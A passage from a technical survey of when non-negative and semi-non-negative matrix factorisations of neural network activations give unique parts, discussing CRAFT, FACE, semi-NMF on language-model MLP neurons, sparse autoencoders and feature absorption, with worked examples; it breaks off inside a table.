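(Fel and colleagues describe the sparsity figures as the share of non-zero weights. But k-means uses one non-zero weight per row and scores 0.95, so the figures must be the share of zeros.)

NMF lies between the other two on all three measures. Its reconstruction error is only slightly above that of principal component analysis, which has the smallest possible error for a given r. Fel and colleagues concluded that NMF offers the best compromise. They found that the results generally improved towards the last layer of ResNet50.

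Their framework also covers sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder trains a small network to compute the weights and allows only a few non-zero weights in each row. The 2023 paper shows examples of parts from one, for the rabbit class, but its table of measurements omits the method, so the paper has no figures comparing sparse autoencoders with NMF.

To measure instability, Fel and colleagues extracted parts from different subsets of 1,000 images, paired the most similar parts, and calculated the cosine similarity of each pair. The similarity is 1 for patterns that are equal up to scale and 0 for patterns with no channel in common. Lower scores are better, so they are presumably one minus the similarity. A score of 0.15 would then mean a similarity of 0.85, or an angle of about 32 degrees between two versions of the same part. That is a noticeable difference for vectors without negative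 entries, which are at most 90 degrees apart.

Stability also differs from uniqueness. Principal components are unique up to sign whenever the table's singular values all differ, yet they were the least stable patterns in the comparison. A program can return nearly the same parts on every run, even when the table has many exact factorisations, if it always starts in a similar place. CRAFT's program starts from an approximate singular value decomposition of X, which would make this more likely.

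In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues acknowledge that the factorisation is "generally not unique" and that they have no formal guarantee. They take some reassurance from the low variance between runs. But the experiment they cite measured how the class score changed as they removed or added parts, for five random seeds. It did not compare the parts themselves, and the small two-channel example shows that different parts can give the same score.

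They suggest that sparsity constraints might help, but cite no condition for uniqueness. Their references include the review by Fu and colleagues, which sets out such conditions, but they cite it only for the claim that NMF yields concepts that are meaningful to people.

### FACE and the classifier's decisions

*FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) raises a different objection, that plain NMF approximates the activations without regard to how the network uses them. Suppose a network predicts class A rather than class B whenever 20 times the second channel exceeds the first, and the activations are (10, 1). The approximation (8, 1) has an error of 2 but leaves the decision unchanged. The approximation (10, 0.4) switches the decision to class B, yet it counts as the better one under plain NMF because its error is only 0.6.

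FACE therefore adds a term to the squared error and minimises

½‖X − UV‖² + λ·KL(p ‖ q).

The vector p contains the class probabilities that the network computes from X, and q contains those it computes from UV. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when p and q are the same and grows as they differ more. The user chooses λ, which sets how much the predictions count relative to the activations. The multiplicative updates do not work with this term, so the program takes gradient steps and replaces any negative entries with zero.

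Bhusal and colleagues compared the three methods on 10,000 correctly classified photographs from ten ImageNet classes, with r = 25. The table shows the results for ResNet-34, averaged over five runs. Deletion measures how sharply accuracy drops as the most important parts are removed, and insertion measures how quickly it recovers as they are put back; higher scores are better for both.

| Method | Squared error | KL divergence | Deletion | Insertion |
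|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.484 | 0.908 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.752 | 0.932 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.891 | 0.969 |

FACE fits the activations least well but stays closest to the network's predictions. The gap in KL divergence between FACE and CRAFT is small here but larger on MobileNetV2, where FACE has 0.221 and CRAFT 0.400. On photographs of trains from COCO, another image collection, CRAFT's reconstruction preserved only 40% of the correct answers, while FACE's preserved them all.

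We should expect FACE to do well on KL divergence, because it is the only one of the three methods that minimises it. The deletion and insertion scores are more informative, since FACE does not optimise them directly. The method needs tuning, however. When Bhusal and colleagues tested different values of r, they set λ to 10⁻⁵ for ImageNet and COCO and to 10⁵ for a collection of celebrity faces. They ran no study with people, and say the effect of the new term on interpretability is unknown.

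Unlike most of the other papers, FACE mentions identifiability. It cites a result by Locatello and colleagues that unsupervised learning cannot reliably find meaningful hidden factors without further assumptions, and proposes agreement with the network's predictions as such an assumption. But the new term depends on U and V only through their product, so although it can change which approximation UV the program finds, it cannot distinguish between different factorisations of that approximation.

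For photographs of rabbits, CRAFT ranked the head as the most important part, while FACE ranked the fur on the body highest. Bhusal and colleagues think FACE's answer is closer to what the network uses. FACE's parts preserve the network's predictions better, but there may be another set of parts that has the same product but ranks the features differently. The main text of the paper gives no condition that would rule this out.

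### Explaining uncertainty

Roberts, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Conceptualizing Uncertainty*, use NMF to find out why a network's prediction is uncertain. They run the network several times on each image with randomly chosen neurons switched off, and compute an uncertainty score from the predictions. They then divide the images into low-uncertainty and high-uncertainty groups, factorise each group's activations separately, and use Sobol indices to measure how much each part affects the probability that an image belongs to the high-uncertainty group.

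In one test, Roberts and colleagues examined whether the parts help to decide which images the network should decline to classify. Each of the 20 runs used 1,000 images, 40% of them from outside the classes the network was trained on. They combined the uncertainty score with checking whether an image's strongest part came from the certain or the uncertain group. This gave higher accuracy on the remaining images, averaged over all rejection rates, than the uncertainty score alone.

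Another test used photographs of dogs, some with added blur or other noise, and unfamiliar images that might be useful for further training. The task was to filter out the noisy images and keep the unfamiliar ones. Sorting by the weights of noise-related parts scored 88.4 on average, compared with 79.9 for sorting by total uncertainty. However, the first method used a classifier trained to recognise noisy patches from their weights, in place of a person inspecting the parts. The second method used no such classifier, so the comparison is biased towards the first.

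Both tests show that the weights carry useful information, which doesn't require a unique factorisation, but explaining the uncertainty depends on the parts themselves. If the table for either group has several factorisations, the two sets of parts can differ even when the groups contain the same features. Roberts and colleagues justify using NMF by the quality of the concepts in earlier work, including CRAFT, and they give no condition for uniqueness when describing the method. They also applied the method to the language model BERT, after adding a ReLU to its last embedding layer to remove the negative values.

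## Factorising the activations of language models, where values can be negative

The image networks in the last section end their layers in a ReLU, so their activations can't be negative. The activations of most language models can be. These models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to that list. Each layer includes a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which multiplies the list by a matrix, applies a fixed function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are the activations of the MLP's neurons. The fixed function is often a smooth variant of the ReLU that can output slightly negative values, and many models then multiply each activation by another number, which can be positive or negative. The residual stream can also contain negative values, because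 layers can add negative numbers to it.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that ordinary NMF does not suit activations with negative values. They warn that preprocessing to remove these values may distort the structure of the data.

### Clipping, splitting and shifting

The three obvious ways to make activations non-negative are to clip them (replace negative numbers with zero), split each neuron into a positive and a negative column, or shift every value up by a constant. Suppose the activations of three tokens are built from two parts, (1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, 1). Token 1 contains the first part, token 2 contains the second, and token 3 contains both.

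| Data | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1, −1) | (1, −1, 1) | (2, 0, 0) |
| Clipped | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | (2, 0, 0) |
| Split | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0) | (2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Shifted by 1 | (2, 2, 0) | (2, 0, 2) | (3, 1, 1) |

In the original data, token 3 is the sum of tokens 1 and 2, and the rank is 2. All three workarounds break this relation and raise the rank to 3, so NMF needs three parts for data made from two parts.

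Clipping moves points that lie outside the non-negative orthant onto its boundary. Roberts and colleagues did this by adding a ReLU to BERT. The many zeros that clipping creates come from the preprocessing, though they may seem to help uniqueness. In the example they don't help, because either the three clipped tokens or the three single neurons can serve as parts.

Splitting loses no information. If we factorise the split table and subtract the negative half of each part from its positive half, we get a factorisation of the original data with non-negative weights. But each token has a zero in at least one of the two columns for each neuron, and non-negative contributions to that column can't cancel out. A part can therefore occur in a token only if every neuron in the part has a non-zero value of the same sign in the token. Token 3 has a value of zero for two neurons, so neither true part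 can occur in it.

Adding a constant to every entry to make the data non-negative moves the data but leaves the tip of the cone at the origin. The tokens (1, −1) and (2, −2) contain the same pattern in different amounts, but after adding 2 to every entry they become (3, 1) and (4, 0), which point in different directions. The added constant is present in every token, like the torso in every Swimmer image. If the constant becomes a separate part, its support in the weights contains the supports of all the other parts, so the factorisation is not unique.

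### Semi-NMF and the missing outer boundary

Semi-NMF factorises the original activations X as UV, where U has no negative entries but X and V can have entries of any sign. With this change, the factorisation is never unique.

Let M be any invertible r by r matrix without negative entries. Then

X = UV = (UM)(M⁻¹V),

and UM has no negative entries either. In ordinary NMF, M⁻¹V would also have to be non-negative, which excludes most choices of M. In semi-NMF, every choice is valid. If r equals the rank of X, the new factorisation is really different unless M only reorders and rescales the parts. For two or more parts such an M always exists, so semi-NMF is never unique without further constraints.

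For example, take the tokens (3, −1) and (2, 2), and let M have rows (1, t) and (0, 1). The second part is always (1, 1), and the first is (2 − t, −2 − t).

| t | First part | Weights in (3, −1) | Weights in (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, −2) | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| 1 | (1, −3) | 1, 2 | 0, 2 |
| 2 | (0, −4) | 1, 3 | 0, 2 |
| 4 | (−2, −6) | 1, 5 | 0, 2 |

At t = 0, the first part raises neuron 1 and lowers neuron 2. At t = 2 it affects only neuron 2, and at t = 4 it lowers both neurons. As t grows, its direction approaches the opposite of the second part's direction. Someone who labelled the first part by the neurons it affects could give it a different label in every row.

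This widens the cone as before, with v₁ − t·v₂ replacing v₁. Semi-NMF sets no outer boundary, so the cone in this example can open until it almost fills a half-plane. The cone must still contain the data, which limits how far it can shrink, so conditions on the weights are still meaningful.

### How little non-negative weights demand

Gillis and Kumar (2014) prove in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* that any table has an exact semi-NMF with at most one more part than its rank. To construct one, we start from any factorisation with k patterns and weights of any sign, and add a pattern equal to minus the sum of the others. The k + 1 patterns now add up to zero, so we can raise all of a token's weights by the same amount until none is negative, without changing the token.

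With the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1), the token (3, −1) has weights 3 and −1. We can make the weights non-negative by adding a third pattern, (−1, −1), with weight 0, and then raising all three weights by 1 to get 4, 0 and 1. The token stays the same because the three patterns sum to zero. Geometrically, a large enough triangle can enclose any finite set of points in a plane.

The best semi-NMF with 100 parts therefore fits at least as well as the best 99 patterns with weights of any sign, so requiring non-negative weights barely restricts the fit. This requirement also no longer prevents parts from cancelling each other, and Lee and Seung explained NMF's ability to find parts by the absence of such cancellation. For example, in the token (3, −1) at t = 0, the first part contributes −2 to neuron 2 and the second contributes 1.

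Sometimes the extra part is necessary. The tokens (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) have rank 2, but no two parts can produce all three using non-negative weights. Gillis and Kumar show that the number of parts, r, can equal the rank exactly when all the nonzero data points lie strictly on one side of some hyperplane through the origin. They add that this is unlikely when there are many more data points than dimensions, unless the data have special structure.

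We can find an exact semi-NMF in polynomial time, whereas exact NMF is NP-hard. But Gillis and Kumar prove that finding the best approximate semi-NMF is NP-hard even for a single part, and that for some tables no best approximation exists.

### Constraints that bring uniqueness back

Since the trouble comes from widening the cone, a constraint that favours narrow cones can help. One option is to require separable weights, so that the parts are among the data. If the parts are also linearly independent, they are determined by the edges of the data's cone. *A Provably Correct and Robust Algorithm for Convolutive Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2019) describes the separable model as the only one known to be both identifiable and tractable for ordinary NMF. The argument about edges doesn't depend on the signs of the parts, so it also applies when parts can have negative values. But the method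 has to impose separability, because wider cones still fit the data.

Minimum-volume factorisation can find a unique set of parts even when they have negative values, provided the weights are sufficiently scattered; the parts don't have to be. According to *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022), one factor of an ordinary NMF is typically sufficiently scattered because it is sparse, but the other often isn't.

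Sparse weights are a third option. Multiplying U by a non-negative invertible M never increases the number of zeros, because we can reorder the columns of M so that its diagonal is positive, and then each entry of UM is at least a positive multiple of the matching entry of U. A preference for zeros therefore works against widening the cone, although it does not by itself exclude cones that tilt in another direction.

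*A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) uses a softer version, applying semi-NMF to the representations of a model that handles both images and text and adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights. This penalty is meaningful only if we fix the lengths of the parts. If every part has length 1, the weights in the two-token example add up to 7.1 at t = 0, 8.8 at t = 1 and 11.1 at t = 2. The smallest possible total is 6.0, which we get by using the two tokens themselves as parts. The penalty therefore pushes the solution towards a narrow cone, which can be too narrow if the true parts never occur alone.

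*Convex Efficient Coding* studies another criterion, for a small network with a non-negative hidden layer. It selects the network with the smallest squared activities and connection strengths among all those that reproduce the data exactly. Whether each hidden unit matches one true source depends on how widely the sources spread and on the angles between their patterns. When two patterns point in similar directions, the penalty can make the network mix sources that it would otherwise keep apart, or the reverse.

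### Groups of neurons in three language models

In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) made the parts sparse rather than the weights. They applied semi-NMF to the MLP activations of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small. They published the study in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

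Shafran and colleagues picked 20 concepts at random from Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of features that researchers have found in language models. GPT-4o-mini wrote ten sentences for each concept. The rows of X are the tokens of these 200 sentences, and the columns are the neurons of one MLP layer. They tested layers from the first to the last, with r set to 100, 200, 300 and 400.

Their program starts from random factors and repeats three steps:

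1. Update the parts by least squares: V ← (UᵀU + λI)⁻¹UᵀX, where λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable.
2. Multiply each weight by the matching entry of √[([XVᵀ]₊ + U[VVᵀ]₋) / ([XVᵀ]₋ + U[VVᵀ]₊)].
3. In each part, keep the 1% of entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. For GPT-2, which has fewer neurons, keep 5%.

Here [A]₊ keeps the positive entries of A, and [A]₋ keeps the absolute values of the negative ones. If X and V had no negative entries, the second step would use the square root of Lee and Seung's ratio. Ding, Li and Jordan devised this rule, which shares the drawbacks of Lee and Seung's updates. Gillis and Kumar add that it converges more slowly than updating one part's weights at a time.

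After the third step, each part describes a small group of neurons. Each MLP neuron adds its own fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. A part's direction in the residual stream is the sum of these fixed vectors, weighted by the part's entries.

The limit on the number of neurons in each part restricts M, because mixing two parts usually gives a vector that involves too many neurons. Suppose that r equals the rank, that no part may involve more than s neurons, and that more than s/2 of the neurons in each true part belong to no other part. Any mixture of two or more parts then involves more than s neurons, so only multiples of the true parts are allowed and the factorisation is unique. Shafran and colleagues do not state such a condition when describing the method, and the condition can fail when parts share many neurons.

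### Labels and detection scores

Shafran and colleagues labelled each part by giving GPT-4o-mini the tokens with the largest weights on it, along with the surrounding words, and asking what the tokens had in common. The labels for Llama's parts included the word "resonate", implementing or establishing something, and historical documentation.

They tested each label on new text. GPT-4o-mini wrote five sentences that fit the label and five unrelated ones. For each sentence, they took the highest cosine similarity between the part and any token's activations. The detection score is the logarithm of the ratio of the average for fitting sentences to the average for unrelated ones, so a positive score means the part matches its label.

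More than 75% of the parts had positive scores across the layers and models. The scores were generally similar to or higher than those of published sparse autoencoders, and higher than those of sparse autoencoders that Shafran and colleagues trained on the same sentences with the same number of features.

The table gives average scores for Llama with different limits on the parts. The steering scores come from the next experiment.

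| Entries kept in each part | Detection at layers 0, 6, 12, 18, 25, 31 | Steering at layers 0, 8, 16, 23, 31 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.99, 1.67, 0.81, 2.35, 1.89, 0.48 | 0.10, 0.27, 0.31, 0.45, 0.31 |
| 5% | 2.60, 1.64, 0.89, 2.29, 1.75, 0.40 | 0.07, 0.23, 0.27, 0.41, 0.29 |
| 10% | 2.51, 1.78, 1.03, 1.86, 1.98, 0.51 | 0.05, 0.23, 0.23, 0.34, 0.27 |

If the logarithm is natural, a score of 2.99 means that the similarity is about 20 times as high for fitting sentences, and 0.48 means 1.6 times as high. Shafran and colleagues call the 1% limit optimal for both steering and detection. It is optimal for steering, but the 10% limit scored higher for detection in four of the six layers. These differences are small compared with the variation between parts, so the detection scores give little reason to prefer any of the three limits.

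### Steering the output

To test whether a part that responds to a concept also affects what the model writes, Shafran and colleagues gave each model the opening "I think that" and amplified one part while the model continued the sentence. They tried seven strengths for both the part and its negative, because some parts suppress a concept. With eight continuations per setting, each part produced 112 texts. GPT-4o-mini gave each text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for fluency. Each part's combined score is the harmonic mean of the two at its best setting.

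For the later layers, the labels were based on the model's output instead of its input. Each part's direction was converted into scores over the vocabulary, and GPT-4o-mini described the tokens that the part promoted or suppressed most.

The comparison covered 100 parts per layer and three alternatives:

- **Published sparse autoencoders.** Shafran and colleagues drew 100 features at random from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, two public collections.
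- **Their own sparse autoencoders.** These had 100 features and learned from the same 200 sentences.
- **Difference in means.** This supervised method starts from a known concept. It subtracts the average activations for 72 unrelated sentences from the average for 72 sentences about the concept.

Semi-NMF scored higher than both kinds of sparse autoencoder at every layer, and often matched or beat difference in means. The absolute scores were modest. For Llama, the best layer in the table averaged 0.45, which is low if the combined score runs from 0 to 2, as its two component scores do.

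The comparison with sparse autoencoders has weaknesses. Shafran and colleagues report that training on such a small data set was unstable, even though they trained 252 sparse autoencoders to find good settings. The published sparse autoencoders were trained on far more text, but the comparison used random features from them, while the semi-NMF parts came from sentences written to express particular concepts. The results show that semi-NMF can find useful directions in a small, focused data set, but they are weaker evidence of how well it would work on general text. The scores also depend on GPT-4o-mini, although its judgements agreed well with people's on a sample of 50 texts (rank correlation 0.8).

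Steering is still a more demanding test than checking whether UV preserves the network's answers. Every exact factorisation has the same product UV, but the parts can steer differently. Amplifying (2, −2) is not the same as amplifying (0, −4), although both fit the two-token example. If a part steers well, that is evidence for it, but another set of parts might steer just as well.

Shafran and colleagues also compared three ways to initialise the factorisation. All three gave similar scores, but random starts needed 3,325 iterations on average, compared with 1,484 for starts from k-means clusters. They don't report whether the three starts led to the same parts.

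### Neurons that weekdays share

Shafran and colleagues next looked at how related parts overlap, using sentences about units of time. The parts for the seven days of the week shared a core group of neurons, and each part also included neurons specific to its day. When they amplified the core neurons in GPT-2 Large, the scores of all seven day names rose by between 4.7 and 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to Sunday raised the score of "Sunday" by 2.6 and lowered the other six. The other days behaved similarly, with small exceptions, such as Thursday's neurons also raising "Wednesday" by 0.6.

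This overlap matters for uniqueness, as we can see with three neurons and a limit of two neurons per part. Let Monday be (2, 1, 0) and Tuesday (2, 0, 1), so that they share the first neuron. Their difference, (0, 1, −1), also involves only two neurons, and Monday equals Tuesday plus this difference. We can therefore replace the Monday part with the difference, keep the Tuesday part, and reproduce every token with non-negative weights and equally sparse parts:

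| Token | Weights of Monday and Tuesday | Weights of Tuesday and the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: (2, 1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Tuesday: (2, 0, 1) | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Both: (4, 1, 1) | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |

In the second version, Monday looks like Tuesday with an adjustment. A limit on the neurons in each part can't rule this out, but a preference for sparse weights would favour the first version.

Shafran and colleagues looked for broader concepts by applying semi-NMF again to the parts, reducing their number from 400 to 200, then 100, then 50. Parts for single days merged into parts for the middle or end of the week, and then into one part for days in general. The researchers tested this more widely on 873 sentences about objects and their components. In Llama, a broad part promoted on average 46% of the tokens that its narrower parts promoted, compared with 5% for randomly chosen parts. In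 Gemma, the figures were 37% and 0%.

They regard this as strong evidence that the hierarchy belongs to the MLP and not to the method. However, the second factorisation rebuilds the narrower parts by adding up the broader ones, so we would expect both to promote some of the same tokens. Comparing with a different set of broad parts that fits equally well would be more informative than comparing with random parts.

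### Follow-ups in 2026

Two later papers build on this work. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) tried to remove knowledge of 18 concepts, such as Harry Potter, from instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. One of their methods finds semi-NMF parts for the concept in the MLP activations and removes those directions from the MLP's weights. CRISP, an existing method, identifies features with a sparse autoencoder and retrains the model to suppress them. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions about the concept that the models still answered correctly. Lower is better, and guessing gives 25%.

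| Method | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-NMF | 43.7% | 43.8% |
| Semi-NMF, plus editing the embeddings | 37.7% | 29.1% |
| CRISP | 32.9% | 36.9% |
| CRISP, plus editing the embeddings | 29.2% | 26.9% |

CRISP removed more in every case. But when Suslik and colleagues retrained the edited Llama models on a few paragraphs about the concept, the models edited with semi-NMF and the embedding edit recovered to only 35%, compared with 70% to 76% for models edited with earlier methods and no embedding edit. The methods change the model in different ways, so we can't tell from these figures which features were better.

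Embeddings are the lists of numbers with which a model first represents each token. To edit them, Suslik and colleagues used another factorisation, in which weights can be negative but each part can occur in only 1% of the tokens. This reverses the choice in the 2025 study by making the weights sparse and leaving the parts unconstrained. Any uniqueness would have to come from the sparsity, because no sign constraint remains.

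*From Directions to Regions* (2026) uses a mixture of factor analysers to divide the activations into regions, each with its own centre and a few directions of variation, rather than fitting a single set of parts for all tokens. In standard factor analysis, rotating the directions within a region does not change the fitted distribution, so the data can determine the region and the space in which it varies, but not the individual directions.

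Barez and colleagues, including Shafran and Geva, write in their survey that semi-NMF can compete with sparse autoencoders in small evaluations, but that large-scale systematic comparisons remain limited. They also describe ordinary NMF as unique when each feature appears in at least one sufficiently pure example. This condition only makes the weights separable, which does not guarantee uniqueness, as the five images used to illustrate the successive projection algorithm showed.

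### What sparse autoencoders are

Sparse autoencoders are now a common tool for finding features in language models. They compute the weights u of a token x with one layer of neurons and then rebuild the token as a weighted sum of parts:

u = ReLU(xE + b) and x ≈ uV.

Training adjusts the matrix E, the constants b and the parts V to make the error small while holding most weights at zero, either with a penalty or by keeping only the few largest. The ReLU prevents negative weights, but the parts can have any sign. A sparse autoencoder is therefore a semi-NMF with sparse weights, except that it can use only weights that its single layer can compute, which makes it fast on new tokens.

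The other difference is that the number of parts, r, usually exceeds the number of dimensions, p. The rank of X is at most p, so r is larger than the rank and the theorems about cones no longer apply. The cone of the parts may even be the whole space. For example, every point in the plane is a non-negative sum of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), so we learn nothing about the data from their cone. The weights are not unique, because we can raise all three by the same amount without changing the point.

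The number of working parts can be much smaller than the nominal r. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that many features learned from MLP activations never became active. With twice as many features as neurons, in some cases fewer than half the features were active enough to interpret, so the useful features did not outnumber the neurons.

### Uniqueness with more parts than dimensions

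When r exceeds p, sparsity has to do the work that the cone did before. Suppose that r parts generated the data and that, for some number s smaller than r, three conditions hold:

- Every token contains at most s parts.
- Any 2s parts are linearly independent, which requires p to be at least 2s.
- For every set of s parts, the data include at least (s − 1)N + 1 tokens that contain only parts from that set, and any s of these tokens are linearly independent. N is the number of ways to choose s parts from r.

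Then every exact factorisation with r parts, non-negative weights and at most s parts per token has the same parts and weights, up to order and scale.

The second condition makes the weights unique once we know the parts. If a token had two different descriptions with at most s parts each, subtracting one from the other would give a linear relation between at most 2s parts, which the condition rules out. For s = 2, this excludes cases such as v₁ + v₂ = v₃ + v₄, where we could not tell which pair a token contains.

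To show that the parts are unique too, we start with any set of s old parts and the tokens built from it. In another factorisation, each of these tokens uses at most s new parts, and there are only N sets of s new parts. If there are (s − 1)N + 1 of these tokens, at least s of them use the same new set. These s tokens are linearly independent, so the old set and the new set span the same space. Different old sets span different spaces, and there are N sets on each side, so the old and new sets match one to one.

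Each new part w belongs to a fraction s/r of the new sets, so it lies in the spaces of equally many old sets. There is only one way to write w with at most s old parts, so all of those old sets must contain every old part that occurs in w. If w contained two or more old parts, too few old sets would contain them all, so w is a multiple of one old part. Two new parts can't be multiples of the same old part, because a new set containing both would span too small a space. The multiples are positive because the weights are non-negative.

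For example, the four single-neuron directions and (1, 1, 1, 1) are five parts in four dimensions, and any four of them are linearly independent. If every token contains at most two parts, there are 10 possible pairs, and 11 suitable tokens for each pair are enough to determine all five parts.

The required number of tokens grows quickly. With 400 parts and two per token, there are 79,800 pairs, and the third condition requires more than six billion tokens. Fewer would probably be enough, because this number comes from a crude counting step. The theorem also requires an exact fit and a strict limit on the number of parts in each token, whereas sparse autoencoders fit activations only approximately, and many use a penalty instead of a limit. Even if the true parts meet all three conditions, a single layer with a ReLU may not be able to compute their weights.

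## Whether the conditions hold in trained networks

To apply a uniqueness theorem to a network, we need to know which inputs contain which concepts and which neurons respond to them. We know this in advance for a stick figure but not for activations, since the concepts are what we hope the factorisation will find. We can still work out what each condition requires of the activations and look for common situations that would violate it.

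### The conditions as claims about activations

In the table, each part is the activation pattern of one concept.

| Condition | What it requires | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Separable parts | For each concept, some neuron responds to that concept and no other | Neurons that respond to several concepts |
| Separable weights | For each concept, some input contains that concept and no other | Concepts that never occur alone |
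| Facet condition | For each concept, r − 1 linearly independent inputs contain exactly none of it | A concept that is faintly present almost everywhere |
| Both factors sufficiently scattered | Most inputs contain few concepts, and most neurons respond to few, so that both sets surround the round cone | Inputs that contain a little of everything |
| No nested supports | For any two concepts, some input contains the first without the second, and some neuron responds to the first but not the second | Broad and narrow concepts, such as "animal" and "dog" |
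| r equals the rank | The concepts' patterns are linearly independent | More concepts than neurons |

Parts are separable if each concept has at least one neuron of its own, even if the rest of its pattern overlaps with others. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes this condition doubtful. In Shafran and colleagues' parts for the days of the week, each day had some neurons that the other days lacked. But a neuron specific to Sunday among the seven days could also belong to any of the hundreds of other parts.

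Whether the weights are separable depends on what we use as rows. One position on the grid of an image network covers a small area, so some positions may show a single concept, such as grass. CRAFT averages the activations over a whole crop, so each row contains every concept in the crop. A token in a language model has a meaning, a grammatical role and a place in the text, and a token with only one of these seems unlikely.

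With CRAFT's 25 parts, the facet condition requires, for each part, 24 independent crops that lack it. With Shafran and colleagues' 400 parts, it requires 399 independent tokens for each. A narrow concept, such as the blade of a chain saw, is absent from most inputs, so finding enough inputs without it should be easy. Finding enough without a broad concept, such as "outdoor scene" in photographs of chain saws, is harder.

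The facet condition can fail when concepts exclude each other, even if each is often absent. Suppose every image shows exactly one of four colours and one of four shapes, always at the same strength. The colours and shapes then behave like two limbs with four positions each. The rank falls below r and the facet condition fails, so we need the separate argument for factorial families.

A component that is present in every input acts like Swimmer's torso, and some of it can appear in any other part. A layer's constants could produce such a component if some of their effect remains after the ReLU. Subtracting each neuron's lowest value, as we did for the pixels of the torso, can remove a component that is equally strong in every input. If its strength varies, the subtraction at best removes the amount that all inputs share. The component is then absent only from the inputs where it was weakest,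 and there may be far fewer than r − 1 such inputs.

All these conditions also assume that activations are sums of the concepts' patterns. But a ReLU layer takes a sum that can include negative terms and sets it to zero if it is negative. If a neuron responds to fur but is suppressed by water, its activation may be zero for an image of a wet dog, even though the image contains fur. NMF would then have to give a coefficient of zero to every part that uses this neuron.

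### Nested concepts

Every input that contains a dog also contains an animal. If the activations follow this pattern, the "animal" and "dog" weights have nested supports, so the factorisation cannot be unique. Here the "dog" vector represents whatever distinguishes a dog from other animals. We can add ε times the "animal" vector to it and lower the animal weights to compensate. The new weights are non-negative as long as ε is no larger than the smallest ratio of animal weight to dog weight among the inputs with a dog. This doesn't depend on the signs of the part vectors, so it also applies to semi-NMF.

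For example, let the animal, dog and wheel vectors be three single neurons. The activations are then the same as the weights:

| Input | Animal | Dog | Wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wheel | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat and wheel | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog and wheel | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The cat and the wheel lie on edges of the non-negative orthant, so every exact factorisation with three parts must include (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The third part must reproduce the dog without adding any wheel, so it can be any vector (ε, 1, 0) with ε between 0 and 1. The data therefore determine the animal vector and the dog weights, but not the animal weights or the dog vector.

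*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, makes the related point about autoencoders that, without further assumptions, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate two features that always occur together. In the dog example, the problem arises because the dog feature never occurs without the animal feature, even though the animal feature can occur without the dog feature, as it does for cats.

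The condition concerns the network's activations, which may not follow the meanings of the words. A network might represent a dog without activating the pattern it uses for other animals. In that case (1, 1, 0) could be the true dog vector, and the input "Dog" would contain no separate animal part. The activations are the same either way, so we cannot use them to determine which description is right.

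### Absorption in sparse autoencoders

Researchers who use sparse autoencoders have reported a similar problem, called feature absorption. Barez and colleagues describe an example from Chanin and colleagues, in which a feature that seems to detect words starting with S may fail to activate on the token "short" because a more specific feature for "short" activates instead. The specific feature's vector has absorbed part of the general one.

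The same thing happens in the example at ε = 1. The dog vector is (1, 1, 0), and the animal weight is zero for both inputs with a dog. Someone who used the "animal" part as a detector would find cats and miss dogs.

Sparsity favours this outcome. To compare the total weights fairly, we rescale every part to length 1:

| ε | Dog vector before rescaling | Non-zero weights | Total of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
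| 0 | (0, 1, 0) | 9 | 9.00 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 1, 0) | 9 | 8.24 |
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | 7 | 7.83 |

A penalty on the total weight therefore favours full absorption. A limit of two parts per input would rule out the factorisation at ε = 0, because the last input needs all three parts. The fit is exact throughout, so reconstruction error would not reveal the absorption.

Chanin and colleagues' test compares the feature with a linear probe, a classifier trained on labelled examples of the concept. Absorption is likely if the probe responds strongly to an input, the feature doesn't, and another active feature points in a similar direction to the probe. In the example, a probe for animals would depend on the first neuron and respond to the dog, while the fitted animal part would not. But the labels reflect what people mean by "animal", so they can't be used to determine whether the network represents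 a dog as an animal plus something else.

### A test with planted parts

We can check a method on data whose parts we know, and then apply some of the same checks to real activations:

1. **Plant.** Choose r part vectors and a table of weights, multiply them, and add noise. Include the situations that might occur in the network, such as nested concepts or a part that is always present.
2. **Fit and match.** Factorise the result and pair each fitted part with a planted one. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. Record the similarity of each pair as well as the average.
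3. **Restart.** Repeat the fit from many random starts, and compare both the parts and the errors.
4. **Resample.** Repeat the fit on random selections of the inputs.
5. **Count zeros.** For each fitted part, collect the inputs in which its weight is close to zero, count how many of them are linearly independent, and compare the number with r − 1. Check the part vectors too, by looking for neurons that belong to one part alone.

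The five inputs above can serve as noiseless planted data. Different starts can end at different values of ε, and we can work out what the checks would give for three of these values. Here r − 1 is 2.

| ε | Similarity to the planted dog vector | Average similarity of all three parts | Independent inputs without "animal" | Does every part have its own neuron? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
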